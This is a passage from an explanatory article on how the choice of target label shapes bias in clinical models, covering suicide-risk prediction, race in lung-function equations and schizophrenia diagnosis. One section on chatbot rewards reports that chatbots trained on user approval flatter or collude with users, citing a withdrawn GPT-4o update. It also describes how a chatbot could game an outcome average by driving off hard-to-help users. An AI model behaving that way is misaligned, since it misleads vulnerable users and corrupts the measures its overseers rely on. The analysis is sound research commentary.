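The researchers suggest several explanations. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health care, and clinicians are less likely to diagnose and treat them when they do get it, so their records contain fewer warning signs. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents, which would make the labels wrong in both training and testing. The model would learn that people like these patients were safe, and the test would count a correct high-risk prediction for one of them as a false alarm. Some evidence that such mistakes happen comes from a study of written accounts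 of violent deaths in 37 US states, described in the review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*. A program recognised suicides among Black people much better when it learned from accounts of Black people's deaths.

A more flexible model did not solve the problem. Coley's team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across the groups, but it wasn't. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, which covers about 25 million visits, also found that more elaborate models did not predict suicide better.

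Changing the label did change the result. The models that Kaiser Permanente's clinics were using in 2021 predicted suicide attempts, not deaths. When researchers audited the one in use in Washington State, they found no racial or ethnic disparities in its performance. Attempts are far more common than deaths, so a model has more examples to learn from. But a hospital usually records an attempt only if the person comes for care or tells someone about it. If Black patients who attempt suicide are less likely to do either, a model could perform equally well across groups on recorded attempts but miss more of Black patients' actual attempts, and an audit against the same records would not detect this.

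Later studies have had mixed results, partly because some of them include very few cases. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models identified none of the attempts by Black patients, but the test data for one task included only one Black patient with an attempt, and the data for another included twelve. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* tested a model on teenagers, including 36,603 Black teenagers, 200 of whom had attempted suicide. The AUC was 0.79 for Black teenagers and 0.82 for White teenagers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

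The most encouraging results come from a health service on the land of the White Mountain Apache Tribe in the southwestern United States. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) tested primary care models from the research network behind Coley's study on 16,835 adults, 85% of them American Indian. The AUC was 0.81 for suicide attempts and 0.86 for suicide deaths, though the researchers had expected the models to do badly. Coley's team had found an AUC of 0.60.

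The label may be part of the reason, because the deaths came from the tribe's own surveillance system rather than ordinary records. But these were also different models, used in a primary care clinic where nearly all the patients belonged to one community. With only 37 deaths, the 0.86 could easily be a few hundredths too high or too low. The models also gave the wrong level of risk until the researchers recalibrated them. A model from Vanderbilt University that relied more on counts of billing codes did worse, with an AUC of 0.68 for attempts. Haroz and colleagues think such counts may depend too much on how a particular clinic works.

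No model could have helped everyone in that study. Of the 36 people whose last 90 days could be traced, only 18 had visited the service in that time for a reason that gave staff a chance to intervene.

Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning*, found a similar limit in Maryland, using suicides taken from the state medical examiner's records. Their models showed no bias by age, sex or race, but were much better at recognising suicides among people with a psychiatric diagnosis, and often among people who had visited an outpatient clinic. This suggests that an audit by race alone can miss the people these models serve worst, those with hardly any medical records. They may be of any race, though groups with poor access to care will contain more of them.

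### What to reward in a chatbot

A mental-health chatbot also has a target, even if nobody has written it down. When developers train it on ratings, the rating is the label. They can use users' approval, experts' ratings or measured improvement in users' health.

User approval is the cheapest target to train on, because millions of users will press a thumbs-up button without being paid. In *When AI Colludes*, the psychiatrist Hina Tahseen (2026) compares training on approval with a clinical error called collusion, in which a clinician accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it. For example, someone with severe depression may sincerely believe that their family would be better off without them, and a clinician who simply agrees has made a mistake.

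Tahseen thinks an AI system is prone to the same error when three conditions hold:

- It gets input from people whose reliability nobody has assessed.
- Its training rewards agreement with them.
- Nothing checks what they say against other evidence.

The first stage of training, on large collections of text, doesn't fit this description well because it doesn't reward agreement with anyone in particular. The conditions often hold when developers train on people's preferences, and later when the chatbot talks with users.

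There is some evidence for this. Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's view of reality or weaken their judgement. Among conversations that users had rated, these got more thumbs-up than average. Tahseen rightly adds that people who leave ratings are not typical, and that the researchers couldn't tell whether anybody had come to believe something false. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it too eager to agree with users. The company attributed the problem to changes in later training and in how it used feedback.

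Tahseen proposes that clinicians help write guidelines for rating responses, which would specify when a chatbot should question a user's account instead of affirming it. This is sensible when a user is manic or believes that the neighbours are sending messages through the wall. But it shouldn't be applied too widely, because in the knee study the patients' own reports led to a better measure than the experts' grades. People know better than anyone else whether they are in pain, but they don't always know why, and they may be wrong about what other people intend.

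The guidelines could also introduce a new difference between groups. A Black man who says the police keep following him may be describing a delusion or something that regularly happens to him. If the clinicians who write the guidelines are too quick to see psychosis in Black patients, the chatbot will learn to doubt true accounts from Black users more often than true accounts from others. Tahseen says that the clinician's task is to test an account, not to disbelieve it, but a chatbot usually can't ask relatives or consult records. Tahseen also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that involving clinicians in this way makes chatbots safer.

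Expert ratings avoid the simplest form of collusion, since the raters don't need the chatbot to agree with them. But psychiatrists often disagree about the same response, and they judge the text without knowing what happened to the person who read it. *It is the journey not the destination* (Morrin et al., 2026) argues that users can deteriorate without any openly unsafe reply, for example because they stop sleeping or withdraw from other people. It recommends that researchers measure what happens to people after a conversation, and link transcripts to health records with the users' consent.

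Improvement is presumably closest to what users of a mental-health chatbot want. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. The 210 participants had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among depressed participants who used Therabot and 2.6 points among those on a waiting list.

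Judging by the waiting-list group, about 2.6 of the 6.1 points would probably have come without the chatbot, so its benefit was about 3.5 points. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for every point of improvement would also reward it for natural recovery, and most of all for conversations with people who were going to get better anyway, which is Tal's problem again. Being on a waiting list may also discourage people, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. The trial measured improvement by participants' own answers to questionnaires, so the problem of self-report remains. Using improvement to train a chatbot is also much harder than using it to test one, as the trial did, because symptoms change over weeks and a conversation may contain hundreds of replies, any of which could have helped or done harm.

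Averaging results only over people who finish can hide a difference between groups. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups start using a chatbot, and 80 finish in the first group but only 40 in the second. If those who finish improve by 3.5 points on average in both groups, the results look equal, although twice as many people benefited in the first. A chatbot rewarded for this average could raise its score by driving away the people who are hardest to help.

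For now, it seems best to use each signal for a different purpose. Experts can rule out plainly dangerous replies. Users can report whether a reply was clear or hurtful, though that doesn't justify using their thumbs-up ratings as a measure of health. Controlled trials can show whether the chatbot helps.

### Choosing and checking a target

Tal suggests that designers ask what the labels reflect, what they are supposed to reflect, and how that differs from what users want to know. The following procedure applies these questions to a clinic that wants a model to choose which patients to phone in the weeks after an appointment.

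1. Write down the decision and the care to hold fixed. "Suicide risk" is too vague. "The chance that this patient will attempt suicide within 90 days if nobody phones" is a target that people can discuss.
2. Trace how a case gets into the label. The hospital records an attempt if the patient survives, comes for care and tells the truth, and if someone then enters the right code. At each step, ask which patients are likely to drop out.
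3. Find a second label that fails for different reasons, even if it covers only a small sample. The clinic could interview a few hundred patients, or obtain the medical examiner's records. Compare groups at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, because overall averages can hide the difference.
4. Count the cases in each group before interpreting the results. Twelve attempts are too few to show that a model is fair or unfair.
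5. Show clinicians what raises and lowers the score, and ask how treatment could have produced each pattern. Include the patterns that nobody finds surprising.
6. Look for evidence about what happens without the phone call. A randomised trial is best, and records from before the clinic began phoning anyone are better than nothing. If there is no such evidence, give a range of estimates and the assumptions behind them.
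7. Check again after the clinic starts using the model. If the calls work, patients with high scores will do well, and a new model trained on the latest records will learn that they were never in danger, just as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

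## Whether a real difference counts as normal: the case of lung function

On average, Black Americans can blow out less air than White Americans of the same age, sex and height. Nobody seriously disputes this measurement, but people disagree about whether a doctor or a model should compare a Black patient with other Black people or with everyone. If the smaller volume is harmless, comparing Black patients with everyone will label healthy people as ill. But if polluted air, childhood infections and dangerous jobs have damaged Black Americans' lungs more often, comparing them only with each other will hide the damage.

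### How a reading becomes normal or abnormal

In a lung-function test called spirometry, the patient takes a deep breath and blows out as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the total volume (FVC) and the volume in the first second (FEV1). Taller people have bigger lungs and older people blow out less, so a figure in litres means little by itself. Doctors compare it with the result of a reference equation, which estimates what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would blow out. The equation's developers fit it to measurements from non-smokers with no diagnosed lung disease.

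The result is a percentage of the predicted value, or a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that value. By convention, the lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of the healthy reference group, so 5% of healthy people fall below it.

In 2012, a research network called the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published separate equations for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average of the four for everyone else. In 2022 it published GLI Global, a single equation for everyone. GLI Global uses the same measurements, weighted so that each of the four groups counts equally. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, recommended it in 2023.

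The society's statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a 40-year-old man who is six feet tall and has an FEV1 of 3.50 litres. The 2012 equation for White people predicts 4.50 litres, with a lower limit of 3.56. His reading is 78% of that prediction and falls below the limit, so it is classed as abnormal. The equation for Black people predicts 3.84 litres, with a lower limit of 2.95, so the same reading is 91% of the prediction and is classed as normal.

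Testing more healthy volunteers can't show which result is right, because each equation already describes its own group well. The definition of "healthy" also includes people who were born prematurely, grew up beside a busy road or have an undiagnosed disease. As Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out, the equation has to predict how a sick patient's lungs would work if they were healthy, which nobody can measure.

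### The correction factor of 1974

Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery, was the first to report spirometry results by race. He claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported that Black Union soldiers had 4% to 12% less lung capacity than White soldiers. He ignored the formerly enslaved soldiers' worse diets, more crowded camps and higher rates of tuberculosis.

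The modern adjustment draws heavily on a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana by Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill. They proposed a correction of 13.2%, which in effect multiplies a Black worker's reading by 1.132 before comparing it with the White standard. The reading for the man in the example would rise from 3.50 litres to 3.96, or 88% of the White prediction, so he would count as normal.

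Rossiter and Weill argued that the Black and White workers lived and worked in similar conditions. They also argued that researchers had found the difference so consistently that social and economic factors "may be unimportant" (quoted in Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025, *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*). This second argument is weak because disadvantage was just as consistent. Even if they shared similar conditions with White colleagues as adults, most of the Black men in the study would have grown up under segregation, and lungs do most of their growing in childhood.

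The same study found no racial difference in how much air the men needed to breathe to reach a given level of exercise. Khazanchi and colleagues think this suggests that judging whether a person is fit to work doesn't require a race-specific standard.

In 1978, US regulators required the cotton industry to adjust lung-function readings for race so that employers wouldn't turn away Black applicants for having lower readings. But in the 1990s, lawyers for the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning used race-specific standards against Black workers in Baltimore, arguing that they were not impaired enough to join a lawsuit seeking compensation over asbestos. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

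Clinics were slower to adopt adjustments for race. In a survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada, 53% still made none in 1990. American and European societies recommended race-specific equations in 2005. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* describes spirometers with a built-in adjustment of 10% to 15% for Black patients, which makes abnormal results in Black children easier to miss.

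### Ideal function minus harm

Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe the problem with a simple formula:

measured function = ideal function − harm

Ideal function is what a person's lungs could do if nothing in their surroundings had ever damaged them. Harm is what pollution, poverty, dangerous work and similar exposures have taken away. The share of the gap between two groups that comes from exposure is

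φ = (average harm in Black people − average harm in White people) / gap in average measured function

For men like the one in the example, the gap is 4.50 − 3.84 = 0.66 litres. Suppose White men of this age and height have lost an average of 0.20 litres to harm. The table shows three of the many possible explanations for the gap.

| Share of the gap from exposure (φ) | White men: ideal − harm | Black men: ideal − harm |
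|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.70 − 0.20 = 4.50 | 4.04 − 0.20 = 3.84 |
| 50% | 4.70 − 0.20 = 4.50 | 4.37 − 0.53 = 3.84 |
| 100% | 4.70 − 0.20 = 4.50 | 4.70 − 0.86 = 3.84 |

The measured averages are the same in every row, so no amount of spirometry data can show which row is true. A model trained on the readings could learn the gap perfectly and still give no information about φ.

A doctor who wants to know whether a Black patient's lungs are worse than they should be might ask what the patient's lung function would be if Black people had suffered only as much harm as White people. For this man, the answer is 3.84 + φ × 0.66 litres. This equals the 2012 prediction for Black people if φ is 0, and the prediction for White people if φ is 1. Anyone who picks an equation therefore implicitly picks a value of φ.

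To find the value that goes with GLI Global, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used a US health survey with lung readings from 9,878 adults, 2,089 of them Black. They moved the 2012 predictions for Black people towards those for White people in small steps, and the resulting z-scores best matched those from GLI Global at 62%. The best match was 39% for Asian adults and 13% for people of other or mixed race. For the man in the example, 62% gives a prediction of about 4.25 litres, so his reading would be 82% of the predicted value.

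The 62% is an assumption implied by the decision to count four groups equally, not a measurement of what pollution or poverty does to lungs. Different weights would have produced a different figure. The developers of GLI Global did not intend to assume anything about exposure, but leaving race out of an equation still implies an assumption about exposure.

The formula also reveals a problem that Adibi and Sadatsafavi don't discuss. GLI Global lowers the prediction for a White man of the same age and height from 4.50 litres to about 4.25, and the argument about exposure doesn't justify that. If part of the gap is harmless, the two groups need different predictions, and if all of it is harm, both need 4.50 litres. On this reasoning, averaging the groups makes the prediction for White patients too low in either case.

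### Evidence about exposure

In earlier work, Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others attributed 26.3% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White adults to social and environmental factors, and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and White adults. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which estimates for Black and White people ranged from 2% to 43%. All these figures are well below 62%.

These estimates may also be too low. Researchers often have to rely on income and education, from which they can tell little about whether someone's mother smoked during pregnancy or how many chest infections they had as a baby. One review of 14 studies put the effect of social and economic status on FEV1 at more than 0.3 litres. That is nearly half of the gap in the example, although it compares richer people with poorer people rather than the average Black person with the average White person. Among bank workers in South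 Africa, a measure of social status explained as much of the variation in lung function as race did.

Others attribute the gap to body shape, arguing that Black people have, on average, longer legs and a smaller chest than White people of the same height. In one study, sitting height explained up to 40% of the variation in lung size that remained after the usual adjustments, but other studies found that body proportions explained much less of the racial difference. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a child's living conditions also affect body proportions. Adjusting for sitting height could therefore again treat some of the harm from poor living conditions as normal.

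The evidence makes it hard to believe that none of the gap comes from exposure, which is what the race-specific equations imply when doctors use them to define health. But the evidence doesn't particularly support the 62% figure either.

### Who gains and who loses

In 2024, US researchers compared the 2012 equations with GLI Global in data from 369,077 people and projected the results onto the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could do the test. About 12.5 million of them would change category for impaired breathing under GLI Global. The table gives the net changes for Black and White people.

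| Result of switching to GLI Global | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating, among workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Unfit for firefighting, among workers exposed to dust or fumes | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
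| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found the same pattern in individual test results. GLI Global raised the rated severity of lung impairment for 22.8% of Black people and lowered it for 19.3% of White people, with almost no changes in the other direction.

The national figures are rough. Most of the people newly classed as unfit for firefighting probably never wanted the job. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates of disability payments.

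A lower result helps a person in some situations and hurts in others. Bhakta and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man with scarred lungs and an FVC of 1.6 litres. Doctors should refer such patients for a possible transplant when their FVC falls below 40% of the predicted value. His is 42% under the equation for Black people and 38% under an average of the groups, so he qualifies for referral only under the average. Another 60-year-old man has lung cancer, and his doctors expect his FEV1 after surgery to be 31% of the predicted value under the equation for Black people but 28% under the average. Patients below 30% have to take an exercise test before surgeons will operate, so he needs the test only if his doctors use the average.

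In one experiment, surgeons became less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung tumour when they saw race-neutral results. This could deny some patients a cure and spare others a dangerous operation. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that race-adjusted equations are no better at predicting complications after surgery. The race-adjusted equations therefore had no proven advantage in choosing patients for surgery, but they made surgeons more likely to recommend it for Black patients.

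These decisions depend on different questions, so one definition of normal can't suit them all. A doctor wants to know whether the patient has a disease that treatment could help. A fire department wants to know whether an applicant can do the work. A court hearing a claim against an asbestos company may want to know how well the worker's lungs would function if he had never handled asbestos, so damage from a polluted childhood would be part of his baseline.

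For jobs, it would make more sense to measure what a person can do. Khazanchi and colleagues argue that the evidence linking spirometry to the ability to work was always weak, and that assessments of impairment should give more weight to how well a person functions. To detect later damage, Bhakta and colleagues suggest comparing people with their own readings from before they started the job, or from their early twenties, when lungs are largest. A personal baseline removes most of the dispute about race, but it can't detect harm from childhood.

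The rules currently conflict. Khazanchi and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the Department of Veterans Affairs and two federal workplace safety agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes. The same reading from a Black worker could therefore count as abnormal at a clinic and normal at a compensation hearing. A model trained on records of "impaired lung function" would learn different labels depending on which equation each laboratory used.

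### Predicting symptoms and death

Doctors would have a good reason to prefer one equation if it predicted illness much better than the other, but the 2024 study found almost no difference. The AUCs of the two equations differed by at most about 0.01 across outcomes that included breathlessness, hospital stays, new lung disease and death.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi then showed that this kind of test can mislead. They studied people who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or disease, and added a deliberately absurd equation that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. The table gives the AUC for five outcomes.

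| Outcome | Race-specific (2012) | GLI Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 20 years | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The absurd equation predicted death best by a wide margin. It doesn't adjust for age, so a low score partly identifies old people, who are more likely to die. It would also classify many healthy 80-year-old women as severely ill. GLI Global could have gained its smaller advantage in a similar way, because it doesn't adjust for race. Black Americans die younger than White Americans for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the lungs, so a score that is lower for Black people will predict death a little better even if their lungs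 are healthy.

Other researchers have asked whether the same score means the same risk in both groups, a test close to calibration by group. Black and White people with the same percentage of predicted lung function have similar survival if the prediction comes from a single equation, whereas with race-specific equations, Black people die sooner than White people with the same percentage. Many specialists consider this the best argument for a single equation, but Bhakta and colleagues warn that the similar survival could be a coincidence, since lung disease is not a major cause of the difference in death rates.

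Direct signs of lung damage are better evidence. Emphysema, which destroys the air sacs, shows up on a CT scan whatever equation the laboratory uses. In one study, Black and White people with the same percentage of predicted FEV1 had more similar rates of emphysema under a race-neutral equation than under race-specific ones. This suggests that the race-specific equations treated some real damage as normal. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) also found no benefit from race-specific equations in predicting breathlessness or the results of CT scans. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* (Ekström and Mannino, 2022) reached the same conclusion about breathlessness in the US population. However, the links between spirometry and symptoms are weak, and none of these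 results shows how much of the gap in lung function is due to harm.

Healthy Black and White people have the same average z-score under the race-specific 2012 equations, but under GLI Global, which leaves race out, Black people's average is lower. An employer who wants equal pass rates may prefer the race-specific equations, while a doctor who wants a score to mean the same for every patient may prefer GLI Global. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues suggests that one equation is unlikely to satisfy both.

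### Lowering thresholds on purpose

GLI Global makes some allowance for harm, but nobody decided how much. Some people want developers to make such allowances deliberately. In an opinion piece for MedCity News, *Is Bias in Clinical AI Good or Bad?* (2026), the physician Shakira Grant points out that Black women in the United States are more than three times as likely as White women to die during pregnancy or childbirth. She argues that a model monitoring pregnant patients should account for this, for example by raising an alert at a lower level of risk for patients in groups known to be in greater danger. She calls this "intentional calibration".

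The proposal combines a higher risk estimate for Black women with a lower threshold, and each needs its own justification. If Black women with the same blood pressure and symptoms really are in more danger, an accurate model should give them a higher estimate. They will then reach the ordinary threshold sooner, and lowering it for them as well would count the same danger twice.

A lower threshold makes sense for a group if an alert does more good for its members than for other patients at the same risk. Suppose a nurse's visit takes staff time valued at 1 unit and is worth 20 units if the patient is in trouble. The hospital should send the nurse when the risk is above 1/20, or 5%. Suppose also that staff often dismiss Black women's complaints, so that without an alert nobody would come in time. The visit might then be worth 33 units to a Black woman in trouble, and the right threshold for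 her would be about 3%. Someone who cares only about accurate estimates and good outcomes could accept this, because the risk estimate stays the same and only the value of acting on it changes.

The lower threshold would produce more unnecessary alerts. Of every 1,000 Black women with a risk of 4%, 960 would get an alert that they didn't need. Such an alert does little harm if it leads to a brief visit from a nurse, but a lot if it leads to an unnecessary caesarean. The lower threshold will also achieve little if staff dismiss alerts about Black women as readily as they dismiss the women's own complaints.

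A developer could get the same alerts by secretly inflating the risk estimate, so that a Black woman with a true risk of 3% appears to have 5%. But doctors use an estimate for more than one purpose, and an obstetrician deciding whether to operate would see the same inflated 5%. Similarly, a single adjustment to lung function affects decisions by the transplant doctor, the insurer and the fire department, helping the patient with some and harming them with others. A hospital that openly adopts a lower threshold can use it only for nurses' visits, count the false alarms, and drop it when care improves. Grant might well agree, since she also asks for transparency and independent oversight.

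When the US organ transplant network adopted the kidney equation without race, it required transplant centres to give Black patients credit for waiting time they had lost under the old one. Khazanchi and colleagues want doctors and agencies to do something similar for lung function by encouraging people whom the old equations disadvantaged to have their impairment rated again. Such remedies compensate patients openly and separately from the medical estimate, so people can argue about whether they are fair without disputing anyone's test result.

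A hospital that publishes different thresholds for Black and White women may face a complaint of racial discrimination that it would have avoided by hiding the adjustment. But patients seem more willing to accept the use of race when someone explains it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 87.9% were comfortable with the use of race in a medical algorithm if their provider explained why. For spirometry, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% preferred GLI Global.

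Specialists tend to hold the opposite view. *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 66 US lung specialists, nearly all at academic hospitals. It found that 64% recommended race-neutral equations and 9% recommended race-specific ones. Neither survey asked about giving different groups different thresholds. Patients might find that harder to accept than a difference in the prediction.

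## Telling error from difference when diagnosis has no independent test

No blood test or scan can confirm that someone has schizophrenia. Psychiatrists diagnose it from what the patient says and does. They look for hallucinations, delusions or disordered speech that have lasted for months and that no other illness explains better. Severe depression and mania (the elated or irritable phase of bipolar disorder) can also cause hallucinations and delusions. The psychiatrist therefore has to judge whether the patient's psychosis (loss of contact with reality) is part of a mood disorder, and a patient who is misdiagnosed can spend years on the wrong drugs.

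Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018), in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, pooled 55 US studies and found that Black Americans' odds of being diagnosed with schizophrenia were 2.42 times those of White Americans. A model trained on US psychiatric records will learn this difference.

### Three explanations for one gap

When a diagnosis is common, an odds ratio makes the difference in percentages look larger than it is. If 20% of the White patients in a hospital have a diagnosis of schizophrenia and the odds for Black patients are 2.42 times as high, about 38% of the Black patients have the diagnosis, not the 48% you would get by multiplying 20% by 2.42.

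Careless interviewing may explain a little of the gap, but clearly not all of it. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks set questions and follows the diagnostic manual's rules, which leaves less room for first impressions. The odds ratio was 1.77 in the 14 studies that used structured interviews and 2.43 in the other 41, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

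Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

- Clinicians mistake mood disorders for schizophrenia more often in Black patients.
- The questions and criteria work differently in the two groups, so that the same answer means less illness, or a different illness, in a Black patient.
- Poverty, discrimination, trauma and other adversity make psychosis more common among Black people.

All three could be true at once. If adversity raised the true odds by 50% and clinicians' mistakes raised the recorded odds by another 60%, the recorded odds would be 2.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.6).

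### Diagnosis by experts who don't know the patient's race

Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, tested the first explanation on 195 patients with psychotic symptoms at a hospital in Cincinnati. Each patient got three diagnoses, one from the hospital's psychiatrist, one from a researcher who conducted a structured interview, and one from two expert psychiatrists who read the medical records and a transcript of that interview. Before the experts read them, editors removed every reference to race and rewrote the patient's words in neutral English. When the experts tried to guess which patients were Black, they did no better than chance.

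The experts diagnosed a mood disorder in 79 patients. The table shows how many of these 79 had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a closely related disorder from the people who had met them.

| Patients with a mood disorder, according to the experts | Number | Schizophrenia or related, hospital psychiatrist | Schizophrenia or related, structured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 17 | 8 | 8 |
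| Black women | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| White men | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| White women | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The hospital's psychiatrists disagreed with the experts on 47% of the Black men but only 15% of everyone else. The structured interviews did no better for Black men, although the interviewers had agreed almost perfectly with one another in practice sessions (kappa above 0.90). Much of the disagreement came from one item on the interview form, whether the patient has had psychotic symptoms without significant mood symptoms. The interviewers answered yes for 47% of the Black men, and the experts answered yes for 15%.

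Strakowski and colleagues report that the hospital and the interviewers often diagnosed schizophrenia in different Black men. They use this to answer the objection that the experts, who never saw the patients, were the ones who were wrong. If these men had shown obvious signs of schizophrenia in person, the two assessments should have picked out the same people.

The study is good evidence that knowing a patient's race can affect a diagnosis, but it is based on only eight men. It could also detect mistakes in only one direction, because all 79 patients were people in whom the experts had found a mood disorder. The comparison therefore can't show how often the hospital missed schizophrenia in other patients, or whether schizophrenia really is more common in one group. Editing a transcript also can't supply information that the interviewer never asked for.

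Gara, Vega and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*, used a similar method with 610 patients at six US sites. The odds that clinicians who knew a patient's race would diagnose schizophrenia were 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. This figure is adjusted for age, sex, income, education, site and whether experts who didn't know the patient's race had found a serious mood disorder.

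The 2.7 isn't adjusted for the severity of psychosis, so it doesn't measure the amount of overdiagnosis. Black and White patients had equally severe mood symptoms, but the Black patients had more severe psychosis. Gara's team takes this pattern as a sign that clinicians give psychotic symptoms too much weight in Black patients, but adversity that makes psychosis worse would produce the same pattern.

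There is also evidence that psychiatrists don't simply react to a patient's race. For *Race, Gender, and Psychiatrists' Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Depression*, researchers gave psychiatrists a standard case of an elderly patient with depression and varied the patient's race and gender, much as auditors now do with language models. Most of the psychiatrists (81%) diagnosed major depression, and the patient's race made no significant difference. But every psychiatrist saw the same clear symptoms, so the experiment couldn't detect psychiatrists who ask Black patients fewer questions about mood. It also didn't involve psychosis, where most of the problems seem to occur.

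### Looking for missed depression

If clinicians overlook depression in Black patients, some Black patients diagnosed with schizophrenia should be depressed. Gara's team looked for such patients in *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018), using the records of 1,657 outpatients in New Jersey. The clinics had to give every new patient, whatever their diagnosis, the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about nine symptoms of depression. The researchers counted only scores of 15 or more out of 27 as a sign of depression, because apathy caused by schizophrenia can push a patient over the usual cut-off of 10.

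Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients (19%) and 2 of 80 White patients (3%) scored that high. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on only ten high scorers. Earlier research suggests that only half to two thirds of people with such scores have major depression, so perhaps four or five of the eight Black patients have it. Some of those may also have schizophrenia.

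At these clinics, 43 Black patients (7.2% of all Black patients) and 80 White patients (7.6% of all White patients) had a schizophrenia diagnosis. The clinics therefore didn't have the disparity that missed depression is supposed to explain, and the researchers don't discuss this. Doctors there may still have misdiagnosed some Black patients, but the study can't show that such mistakes produce the national gap.

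Diagnoses of schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania, provide another hint. Bazargan-Hejazi, Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits*, analysed 1,155 visits to US doctors' offices for psychotic disorders. Black patients had 1.94 times White patients' odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, but only 0.42 times their odds of a schizoaffective diagnosis. This would happen if doctors recognised the psychosis but overlooked the mood symptoms, or if Black patients had fewer mood symptoms. Nobody re-examined the patients to find out which explanation was right.

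### Symptoms that differ between groups

A clinician who treats everyone alike can still make more mistakes with one group if the illness looks different in that group. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* (Li, Richards and Goes, 2023) compared the symptoms of 775 Black and 3,648 White people with the most severe type of bipolar disorder. The Black patients had 2.45 times the odds of reporting persecutory hallucinations and 0.44 times the odds of reporting an abnormally elevated mood. A psychiatrist who learned to recognise mania from elated White patients could easily mistake a patient with persecutory hallucinations and little elation for someone with schizophrenia.

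These patients had all been diagnosed with bipolar disorder in a research interview, so the study leaves out anyone whose symptoms were unusual enough to mislead the interviewers. The interviewers also knew each patient's race. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether patients described their symptoms differently or interviewers rated them differently.

Distrust is another symptom that may mean different things in the two groups. MDedge, a medical news site, describes research by Whaley in which distrust was associated with depression in Black Americans but not in White Americans. A depressed Black patient who is wary of a White psychiatrist may therefore seem paranoid.

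### Psychosis in England

The strongest evidence that psychosis can really be more common in one group comes from England. In the AESOP study, reported in *Incidence of schizophrenia and other psychoses in ethnic minority groups* (Fearon, Kirkbride and colleagues, 2006), researchers looked for everyone aged 16 to 64 in parts of London, Nottingham and Bristol who came to mental health services with psychosis for the first time. They found 568 people and summarized each case from an interview, or from the person's notes if the person refused one. Panels of clinicians then agreed on a diagnosis from material that didn't mention ethnicity.

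| New cases a year per 100,000 people | White British | African-Caribbean | Black African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 7.2 | 70.7 | 40.3 |
| Mania with psychosis | 2.2 | 15.5 | 12.3 |
| Depression with psychosis | 3.6 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| All psychoses | 20.2 | 140.8 | 80.6 |

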